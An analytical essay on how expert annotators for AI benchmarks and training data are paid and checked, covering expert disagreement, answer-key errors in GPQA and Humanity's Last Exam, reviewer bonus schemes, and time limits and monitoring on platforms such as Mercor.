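Conforming would matter less if experts nearly always agreed, because an annotator could then expect a qualified reviewer to reach the same answer. Recent evaluations of AI systems suggest that agreement depends heavily on what the experts are judging.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests chatbots on medical conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a later medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of these physicians about whether a reply met a given criterion. Most cases were judged by two physicians.

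In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts rated 75 add-on "skills" for AI agents that do medical research. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people wrote their own scoring criteria and then graded answers to open-ended business cases. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test in which three experts independently graded the same AI-made reports, spreadsheets and slides.

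| Source | What experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of professional work is better | 70.8% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a medical reply meets a criterion | Unanimous in 77.5% of cases |
| *MedSkillAudit* | Overall rank of a medical research skill | Same rank in 37.3% of cases |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Percentage score for a business case | Within ten points in 46.7% of pairs |
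| Singh and colleagues | Whether a file meets a criterion that states the expected answer | 99.8% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because two people are more likely to agree by chance on a yes-or-no question than on a rank. The HealthBench figure in particular is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because physicians marked criteria as met 77.0% of the time. Someone who marked every criterion as met, without reading anything, would agree with a physician almost as often as another physician would. On a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, physicians scored between 57 and 73 out of 100 against each other, depending on the theme, while someone who marked every criterion as met would score about 44.

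The figure from Singh and colleagues is very high because experts did the difficult part before anyone graded. A professional spent three to eight hours on each task, gathering the files, solving the problem and writing the criteria, and a second person in the same occupation reviewed the result. Each criterion specifies the value or property to look for, so graders mostly have to check whether it is there. Even an AI grader without access to the task's source files agreed with the experts on 96.2% of criteria. But if a criterion contained the wrong number, three careful graders would all grade against it.

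This solution also works only if somebody can write down the answer in advance, so it suits a figure in a financial model better than a judgement about how bluntly to advise a frightened patient.

### What limited agreement does to tests of effort

Disagreement on this scale makes testing an expert's effort very time-consuming. In GDPval's comparisons, 71% agreement between attentive experts would make *c*, the informativeness of each check, about 0.42. A requester would then need about 1,340 checks to distinguish an annotator who reads every item from one who reads 80% of them, with a 5% risk of error each way. Each check takes over an hour, so assessing one person would take more than eight months of full-time expert work.

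Detecting someone who submits an AI model's verdicts would be nearly as hard. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with GDPval's experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Telling this annotator from an honest expert would take about 900 checks. These calculations are approximate because GDPval's graders could also declare a tie.

The problem may get worse as models improve. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed more about weaker models, whose work was easier to distinguish from a professional's. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies but disagreed about borderline ones. Agreement is therefore least useful for judging effort when a developer asks experts to compare two good answers to a hard question.

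Self-consistency checks may not help either, because even an attentive expert may answer differently the second time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. In cases of atypia, a borderline diagnosis, they repeated their first judgement only 53% of the time. This is better than chance, because they were choosing among several diagnoses, but a manager who expected 95% consistency would wrongly suspect most of them of carelessness.

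### Paying for quality that nobody can prove

When quality is a matter of opinion, an annotator cannot easily prove that she earned a bonus. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, working paper 1993, published 1994) analyses promises that no court can enforce. An employer will keep such a promise only if the future relationship is worth more to it than the bonus it would save by not paying. If a company gains $500 a month from keeping a particular annotator, a $2,000 bonus is believable when she is likely to stay for a year, but not when the project lasts two weeks. Discretionary bonuses should therefore work better for an internal pool, or for contractors whom a vendor keeps for a long time.

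Bentley MacLeod's *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (2003) models a case where the employer and the worker each form a private opinion of the work. If the employer saves money by calling good work bad, it has a reason to be unfair, so an unfair judgement must also harm the employer, for example because the worker retaliates. This conflict is wasteful, and it happens more when the two often disagree about quality. The best contract therefore varies pay less than it would if both sides could prove quality. For expert labels, this suggests paying most annotators the same and withholding money only for plainly unacceptable work.

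A labelling company could also put the fee for each rejected label into a training fund. It would then spend the same amount whatever the reviewer decided, so it would have no financial reason to reject good work.

Expert labels resemble what economists call credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. After a repair, a driver can tell that her car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. Similarly, a developer may see its model improve without learning whether a particular specialist's label was right.

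Sellers of credence goods can do too little work, do more than the customer needs, or charge for work they never did. An annotator could answer from memory when she should have looked something up, write 60 criteria where 20 would do, or bill three hours for one hour of work. Time records help with false billing, and paying by the hour instead of by the criterion removes the reason to pad the list, but neither ensures that she looks anything up. MacLeod and Tan find that contracts for expert sellers, such as physicians and financial advisers, are significantly more complex to design than contracts based on an employer's authority.

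### Blaming experts for poor data

Managers who cannot judge expert work may be too quick to blame disappointing results on laziness. *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022) draws on interviews with 68 people developing AI for places with few resources. These developers relied on experts such as farmers and radiologists, but mostly had them collect data through repetitive, standardised tasks. They blamed poor data on the experts, whom they saw as corrupt, lazy or non-compliant. According to a passage of the study quoted in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, the developers responded with "surveillance and gamification to discipline workers".

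Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan argue that developers should instead involve these experts in designing the datasets and models. Their argument is a serious objection to assuming from the start that people shirk. A radiologist who thinks a form leaves out the important finding can either break the form's rules or submit a poor label, and a manager who knows nothing about radiology may see only non-compliance.

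The HealthBench results give the criticism some support. Differences between individual physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Excluding seven physicians with unusual grading patterns reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no such uncertainty. The rate was 13.4% when the information was complete but the medical question itself was uncertain.

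This does not rule out carelessness. If every physician sometimes skimmed, the resulting errors would be part of the 81.8% of variation that neither the criterion nor the physician explained. Missing context also accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The interviews recorded what developers believed about experts, not how often those beliefs were correct.

People hired as experts sometimes shirk, as the spam in Scale's work for Google showed, although that case is better evidence of poor screening than of real specialists' habits. A requester should take possible shirking seriously, but look for missing information before concluding that a qualified person did not try.

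### Making expert review more reliable

Written reasons give a less expert reviewer something to check. If the pharmacist cites the official prescribing information, the chance that the reviewer chooses the wrong answer might fall from 70% to 40%. She would then earn $12 on average by answering honestly and $8 by conforming. In the project by Singh and colleagues, the people who wrote the criteria justified 99.6% of them, including where in the files the answer came from. But a chatbot can produce a persuasive reason with a false citation, so the reviewer has to open the source.

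A second expert helps most if she labels the item without seeing the first label. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time on a choice between two answers, and their errors are independent. If a third expert decides whenever the first two disagree, accuracy rises to about 90%, with an average of 2.3 labels per item. The gain is smaller if the experts share a mistaken belief, because the first two will then agree on the wrong answer and nobody will consult the third.

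When two experts disagree, discussion can help more than a third vote if one has noticed something the other missed. But they may also agree only because the junior annotator defers to the senior one. Both should therefore record their answers before they talk, and the project should keep those answers. If the same person always changes her mind, the discussions probably aren't a reliable way to reach the correct label.

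Appeals protect annotators from mistaken reviewers, but only if appealing takes little time. Suppose the pharmacist can appeal to another pharmacist, who decides correctly 80% of the time. If an appeal takes $3 worth of her time, honest labelling earns her $15.10 on average and conforming earns $14.30. If it takes $5 worth, conforming earns slightly more, $14 compared with $13.70. Successful appeals also help the project find its weakest reviewers.

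The surest protection against conformity is to check labels against real outcomes, such as a biopsy that shows whether a radiologist read a scan correctly. Annotators can't improve their results on such a check by guessing what a reviewer thinks, because the outcome doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion. If one item in 20 eventually has a definite answer, a bonus of just over $160 for each label that proves correct would outweigh the $8 the pharmacist gains by conforming.

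Such answers may arrive months later, and many labels never get one. In an earlier study, Sambasivan and others interviewed 53 AI practitioners and found that 92% had experienced data problems that caused damage at later stages, often after a delay. An employee will probably still be there when the result arrives, so she can learn from it as well as collect the bonus. To pay the bonus to a contractor on a two-week project, the vendor would have to keep the money in reserve and find her again.

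## Paying experts for results that can be counted

A requester who cannot judge a specialist's work can pay for a result that is easy to count, such as other experts reaching the same answer or an AI model getting the question wrong. The organisers of two well-known tests of AI models paid question writers this way. Later checks of the answers show that their quality depends heavily on which result is rewarded.

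### GPQA: questions that other experts can answer

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that people should not be able to answer just by searching the web. Specialists wrote the questions, and two other specialists in the same field tried to answer each one. The writer could revise the question once, after the first specialist had commented on it. Three skilled people from other fields, who could use the web, also tried to answer each question.

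A question writer earned one bonus when the specialists answered correctly and another when the outsiders did not. Both groups also earned bonuses for correct answers. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the experts' pay at about $95 an hour.

The bonus for specialists' answers tied the writer's pay to correctness. Suppose, with invented figures, that two specialists and three outsiders try her question, and she earns $25 for each specialist who gives her answer and $10 for each outsider who does not. If her question is sound, specialists give her answer 80% of the time and outsiders give a different one 65% of the time, so she earns $59.50 on average. If her answer is wrong, specialists give it only 10% of the time and outsiders give a different one 80% of the time, so she earns $29. If she were paid only for outsiders' failures, she would earn more with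 the wrong answer, $24 compared with $19.50.

Specialists gave the intended answer 65% of the time and outsiders 34%, while guessing would give 25%. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives these figures for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, but they describe the full collection. In about a quarter of the cases where specialists disagreed with the question's writer, they later recognised their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the specialists' figure to 74%. The other 26% includes both faulty questions and sound ones that lay outside the specialist's knowledge.

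A question entered the Diamond subset only if both specialists answered it correctly, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. The top score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) was 95.45% in September, so the best model disagreed with the answer key on only about nine questions. This suggests that few answers in the key are wrong, although models may have learned some of them from copies online.

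Even this scheme paid specialists for matching the answer key, which could be wrong. One physics question asked for the Kraus operators of a quantum state, although only processes that change states have them, and the intended answer contained a wrong coefficient. The first specialist missed the intended answer, but afterwards accepted it, admitted a careless mistake and praised the question. The second noticed the faulty wording, but the writer had already used her one revision. A physicist who later contacted the team could still tell which answer was meant to be correct. As in Prendergast's model, people paid to match someone's answer have a reason to work out what that person thinks.

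Every GPQA writer could earn the bonuses, so the results do not show how much the bonuses improved the questions. The same is true of *QuALITY* (2021), an earlier reading-comprehension test whose 22 writers earned $21.05 an hour on average. They received both bonuses for hard but answerable questions and detailed feedback after each round, so either could have improved the questions.

### Humanity's Last Exam: questions that AI models fail

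The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised a larger test, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The organisers invited experts to submit questions and offered $500,000 in prizes, plus co-authorship of the paper for those whose questions were accepted. A question went to human reviewers only if leading AI models failed it. Writers made about 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check.

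Expert reviewers then examined these questions, but they did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than about five minutes. GPQA's specialists had to solve each question without seeing the writer's answer, but these reviewers did not have to. The final test has 2,500 questions.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for biology, used human reviewers and AI tools to audit the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research contradicted about 29% of them (±3.7 percentage points). FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

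The organisers had already said they would clean up the test. Scale AI advertised a bounty for the first person to report each major error. Phan and colleagues later estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers overall, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Their 18% is lower than FutureHouse's 29% partly because the two reviews used different methods. Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

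The most extensive correction so far is Zhai, Wang and colleagues' *HLE-Verified* (2026), a project by Alibaba and its Qwen AI team. They approved 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and marked the other 689 as uncertain. The team also corrected written explanations, and often marked questions as uncertain because nobody available could settle them, so the share of answers that were right could be higher than the 27% approved unchanged.

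### How a filter can collect wrong answers

A model that answers a question correctly is marked as failing if the question writer's own answer is wrong. Requiring models to fail therefore lets through questions with wrong answer keys as well as questions that are too hard for the models.

Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts, or 3,500, had wrong answers, and that no model happened to give the same wrong answer. All 3,500 would pass and make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers, even if the prizes had no effect on anyone's care. This share grows as models improve. If the models had failed on only half as many sound questions, the same 3,500 errors would have made up 42% of the questions that passed.

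Zhai and colleagues compared models' scores before and after the corrections. The first two columns below cover only questions where the team had changed the question or its answer.

| Model | Changed questions, original version | Changed questions, corrected version | Whole test, corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46.8% |
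| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 36.4% |

Models gained 30 to 40 percentage points on the changed questions. After the corrections, they also did better on these questions than on the test as a whole. The selection effect would produce this result, because a question with a wrong answer key can pass the filter without being hard.

Two features of the project may exaggerate the pattern. The whole test still contains the 689 uncertain questions, some of which probably have wrong answers that lower the overall score. The team also used AI models to help find errors and suggest corrections, so the new answers may lean towards those that models tend to produce, although human experts made the final decisions.

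The prizes could have changed writers' behaviour as well. When several models give a different answer from the writer's, she has some reason to think hers is wrong, but under these rules those answers move her closer to a prize. If she rechecks her work and finds a mistake, she loses a question that had already passed. She can also keep altering a question until the models fail, and one of the alterations may introduce a mistake.

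The audits examined only accepted questions, so they cannot show how common this was. To measure the selection effect, the organisers could have had experts check a random sample of all 70,000 attempts, including those the models answered correctly. To measure any change in care, they would have had to randomly assign writers to receive either prizes or a flat fee. Equal error rates in the two groups before the filter would suggest that the prizes had not made writers more careless.

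### Paying reviewers to find errors

Jin and colleagues blame the errors in Humanity's Last Exam on rewarding writers for questions the models got wrong and paying reviewers a flat rate. They tried a different payment scheme for reviewers of their own test, KINA, which has 899 questions in 261 subjects. KINA used a similar filter, keeping only questions that at least three of five leading models failed, so questions with wrong answer keys were again more likely to get through.

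Two people reviewed each question separately. The reviewer with the higher-scoring review earned a bonus, but only if the score passed a minimum, so two careless reviewers could not share the money. The team also audited 5% to 10% of approved questions at random and penalised both reviewers if it found a flaw.

In their model, a reviewer chooses to be careful if the bonus exceeds Δ*C*/Δ*p*, where Δ*C* is the extra cost of careful work and Δ*p* is how much it raises her chance of winning the bonus. If careful work costs her an extra $15 in effort and raises her chance by 30 percentage points, the bonus has to exceed $50.

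During an early phase with flat pay, reviewers rejected questions or had them revised in 41% of cases. After the pay scheme changed, this rose to 58%, while the share of approved questions that failed an audit fell from 8.7% to 3.4%. Rejecting more questions at random would not have lowered the failure rate, so the reviewers had probably become better at finding flaws.

The bonus may not have caused all of the improvement, because audits and penalties began at the same time, and the writers and reviewers may have changed between phases. Jin and colleagues also say the flat-pay phase had no audits, but they don't explain where its 8.7% came from. They call the comparison observational and leave a randomised test to future work.

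### Expert platforms in 2026

Commercial vendors usually pay experts by the hour rather than offering prizes, but they also count some results. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more on platforms such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and micro1. In *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* (Conversations with Tyler), Mercor's chief executive discusses why the company pays poets that much.

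Some projects require experts to write "stumpers", requests that an AI model cannot handle, and then a rubric for a good answer. Dzieza describes a retail specialist who had to write requests for stock-management dashboards that models would fail to build. The time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Eventually she turned off Mercor's monitoring software and asked chatbots how to change her request to make them fail. She then used another chatbot to check whether the result looked AI-written.

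The company could count the stumper as a success, but it had wanted a professional's knowledge of where models go wrong in her field. The stumper may still have been good, since a model may well be able to find requests that models fail. But Mercor had forbidden AI assistance, and the developer would not have known it was paying for some.

Another worker, a television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris, under-reported his hours instead. The Insightful software records work to the second, and Mercor may deduct time that it classes as unproductive. Chris saw people disappear from projects after they mentioned that a task had taken too long. He began to read the instructions with the timer off, and when he reached the time limit he stopped the timer and finished the work unpaid. If enough people do this, tasks will appear to take less time than they do, and managers may cut the limit again.

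A time limit can also turn hourly pay into something close to a fee per item. At a hypothetical rate of $60 an hour, an expert can earn up to $480 for a task with an eight-hour limit, and up to $210 if the limit is three and a half hours. If the task takes five hours, an expert working under the shorter limit can rush, work unpaid or risk removal from the project. If she finishes early, she is paid for fewer hours.

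Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers across the industry, and almost all said that demands rose while time limits and pay fell as projects continued. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk to him, but other accounts are similar. Human Resources Director (2026), in *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job*, reports that Amanda Brown, a biology professor who worked through Mercor and Handshake, found that her hours grew and her deadlines tightened. It also describes a person rating Google's AI answers whose time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15.

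Mercor defends its software as necessary to record hours accurately and prevent cheating, by which it means using AI. Fortune reports that Mercor's contractors have no set hours and that projects last weeks or months. According to the blog AI Productivity, Mercor ended a project called Musen, which employed about 5,000 people, and offered lower-paid work with what it called "steadier task volumes" and a higher limit on weekly hours.

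### Short projects and reputation

When a buyer cannot measure quality, a seller may still do good work to protect her reputation or win the next contract. Short projects weaken both motives. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler says in a passage published by Longreads (2026) that she was "hired and fired on seven different projects over four different platforms" between February and April. Mercor told her that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change.

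An expert's incentive to work carefully depends on how much care improves her chance of getting the next project. Suppose another project is worth $2,000 more to her than her best alternative, and careful work raises her chance of an invitation from 50% to 60%. Care is worth $200 to her. If the vendor cancels half of its projects before they start, care is worth only $100, because cancellations affect careful and careless people alike. If she believes that managers choose people mainly for speed, care may be worth nothing to her.

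Secrecy also stops experts from building a reputation elsewhere. Dzieza reports that workers are not allowed to name the developer even if they discover it, and that one Mercor agreement lets them describe their work only in very general terms. Unlike a freelance translator, who can show a new client her earlier translations, a Mercor expert has no such evidence, so the value of her record depends on Mercor keeping it accurately and using it.

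Mercor is in a good position to invite its most careful workers back, because it deals with tens of thousands of people and many of them work on one project after another. High pay also gives experts something to lose. If Mercor consistently rewarded care in this way, its contractors could have better long-term incentives than a developer's temporary employees. But workers can only respond if they see careful people being invited back. Those who see colleagues disappear from a project after missing a time limit will reasonably conclude that speed matters most.

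### When more pay does not improve expert work

The theory assumes that a worker offered more money for a measured result will try harder to achieve it. A requester can test this by offering a bonus to a random half of its experts and having other specialists audit the work of both groups without knowing who received the offer. The table shows how to interpret the results.

| Response to the bonus | Time spent | Counted result | Quality in the audit |
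|---|---|---|---|
| More care | Usually rises | Improves | Improves |
| Effort goes to the counted result alone | May rise or fall | Improves | Stays the same or falls |
| Tries harder but lacks the skill | Rises | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| No response | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The GPQA outsiders came close to the limits of their skill. They spent more than 35 minutes on a typical question, with web access and a large bonus for a correct answer, and still scored only nine percentage points above guessing. Their scores overstate how badly a clever outsider would do on ordinary specialist questions, because GPQA's writers earned money for questions that outsiders could not answer. The result is still good evidence that a bonus cannot make up for a generalist reviewer's lack of specialist knowledge.

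The retail specialist responded to her incentive by doing what the project counted and neglecting what nobody could see, as in the multitask model. Writers for Humanity's Last Exam may have done the same, but the selection effect could have produced many of the errors even if they had not.

An expert who does not respond may already be working as carefully as she can, or she may not care about the money. The audit can distinguish these cases, because her work will be good if she is already being careful but may be poor if she is indifferent to the money. None of the expert projects described here published such a test, so nobody knows how many specialists respond in each way.

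### Norms, interest and training a replacement

Some evidence suggests that professional habits survive poor incentives. Chris could have kept within his time limit by skipping the instructions, but he read them in unpaid time. Pride in his work may explain this, although he also feared removal from the project and may have expected a reviewer to reject careless work. GPQA attributes the long time outsiders spent on its questions partly to their interest in them, but the large bonuses could have had the same effect.

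Interest in the work helps some people stay. Katya enjoyed her first Mercor project, which she said felt like a real job. One journalist told the Reuters Institute that she could use many of her journalism skills in her everyday AI training work. Both were describing why they liked the work, and nobody compared their labels with those of less interested colleagues.

Many experts also dislike the thought of training a replacement, but they respond differently. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist, trained models for Mercor in Portuguese and creative writing. *Human Resources Director* reports that she came to believe her work was "making this more of a monster", and that she left the industry for a job in sales. Katie Williams, a video editor who had rated clips for Mercor for six months, joked to friends that she was training AI to take her job, according to *Futurism*.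 Dzieza interviewed a screenwriter and single mother who shared these doubts but needed the money.

This evidence shows that reluctance affects whether people take the work and how long they stay, but not that it leads them to do the work badly on purpose. Similarly, in the experiment with tumour images, learning that the task had a good purpose brought in more workers but did not make them more accurate. Reluctance could still lower quality if the specialists with the best alternatives leave first. Rein and colleagues found that people with the deepest expertise usually have good jobs and little need for extra income, so a requester may have to rely on their interest in the project to recruit them.

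### Alternatives to paying by results

Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, as long as the requester pays for the hours the task actually takes. A project could base its time limit on a paid pilot and let experts request more time without a penalty. OpenAI paid by the hour in its second project on summaries, but it changed too many other things at once to show what effect hourly pay had. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned specialist annotators to hourly pay or payment by results.

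Longer engagements would make future work more valuable and give experts time to learn how their earlier labels turned out. QuALITY's writers worked in several rounds and received feedback from the people who answered their questions, which gave them a chance to learn and a reason to improve. QuALITY had no comparison group of writers on one-off contracts. A developer that cannot promise continuous work could promise a fixed number of paid hours, so the expert loses less money if the work is cancelled.

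Authorship credit may attract people who do not need the money. Humanity's Last Exam offered it alongside cash prizes, so its separate effect on quality is unknown. The organisers gave credit for accepted questions, the same result that the prizes rewarded. An error in one question also does little harm to someone with hundreds of co-authors. Credit would be more closely tied to correctness if the organisers put the writer's name beside each question and credited the writer only after another expert had solved it independently.

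The most relevant evidence for direct contact with researchers comes from IBM's comparison of two pools, although the pool with that contact also had more experience and hourly pay. Contact would let a radiologist explain what a form is missing before she has to fill it in wrongly. It could also help researchers tell a faulty question from a careless answer, which GPQA's team found difficult even after reading the specialists' comments.
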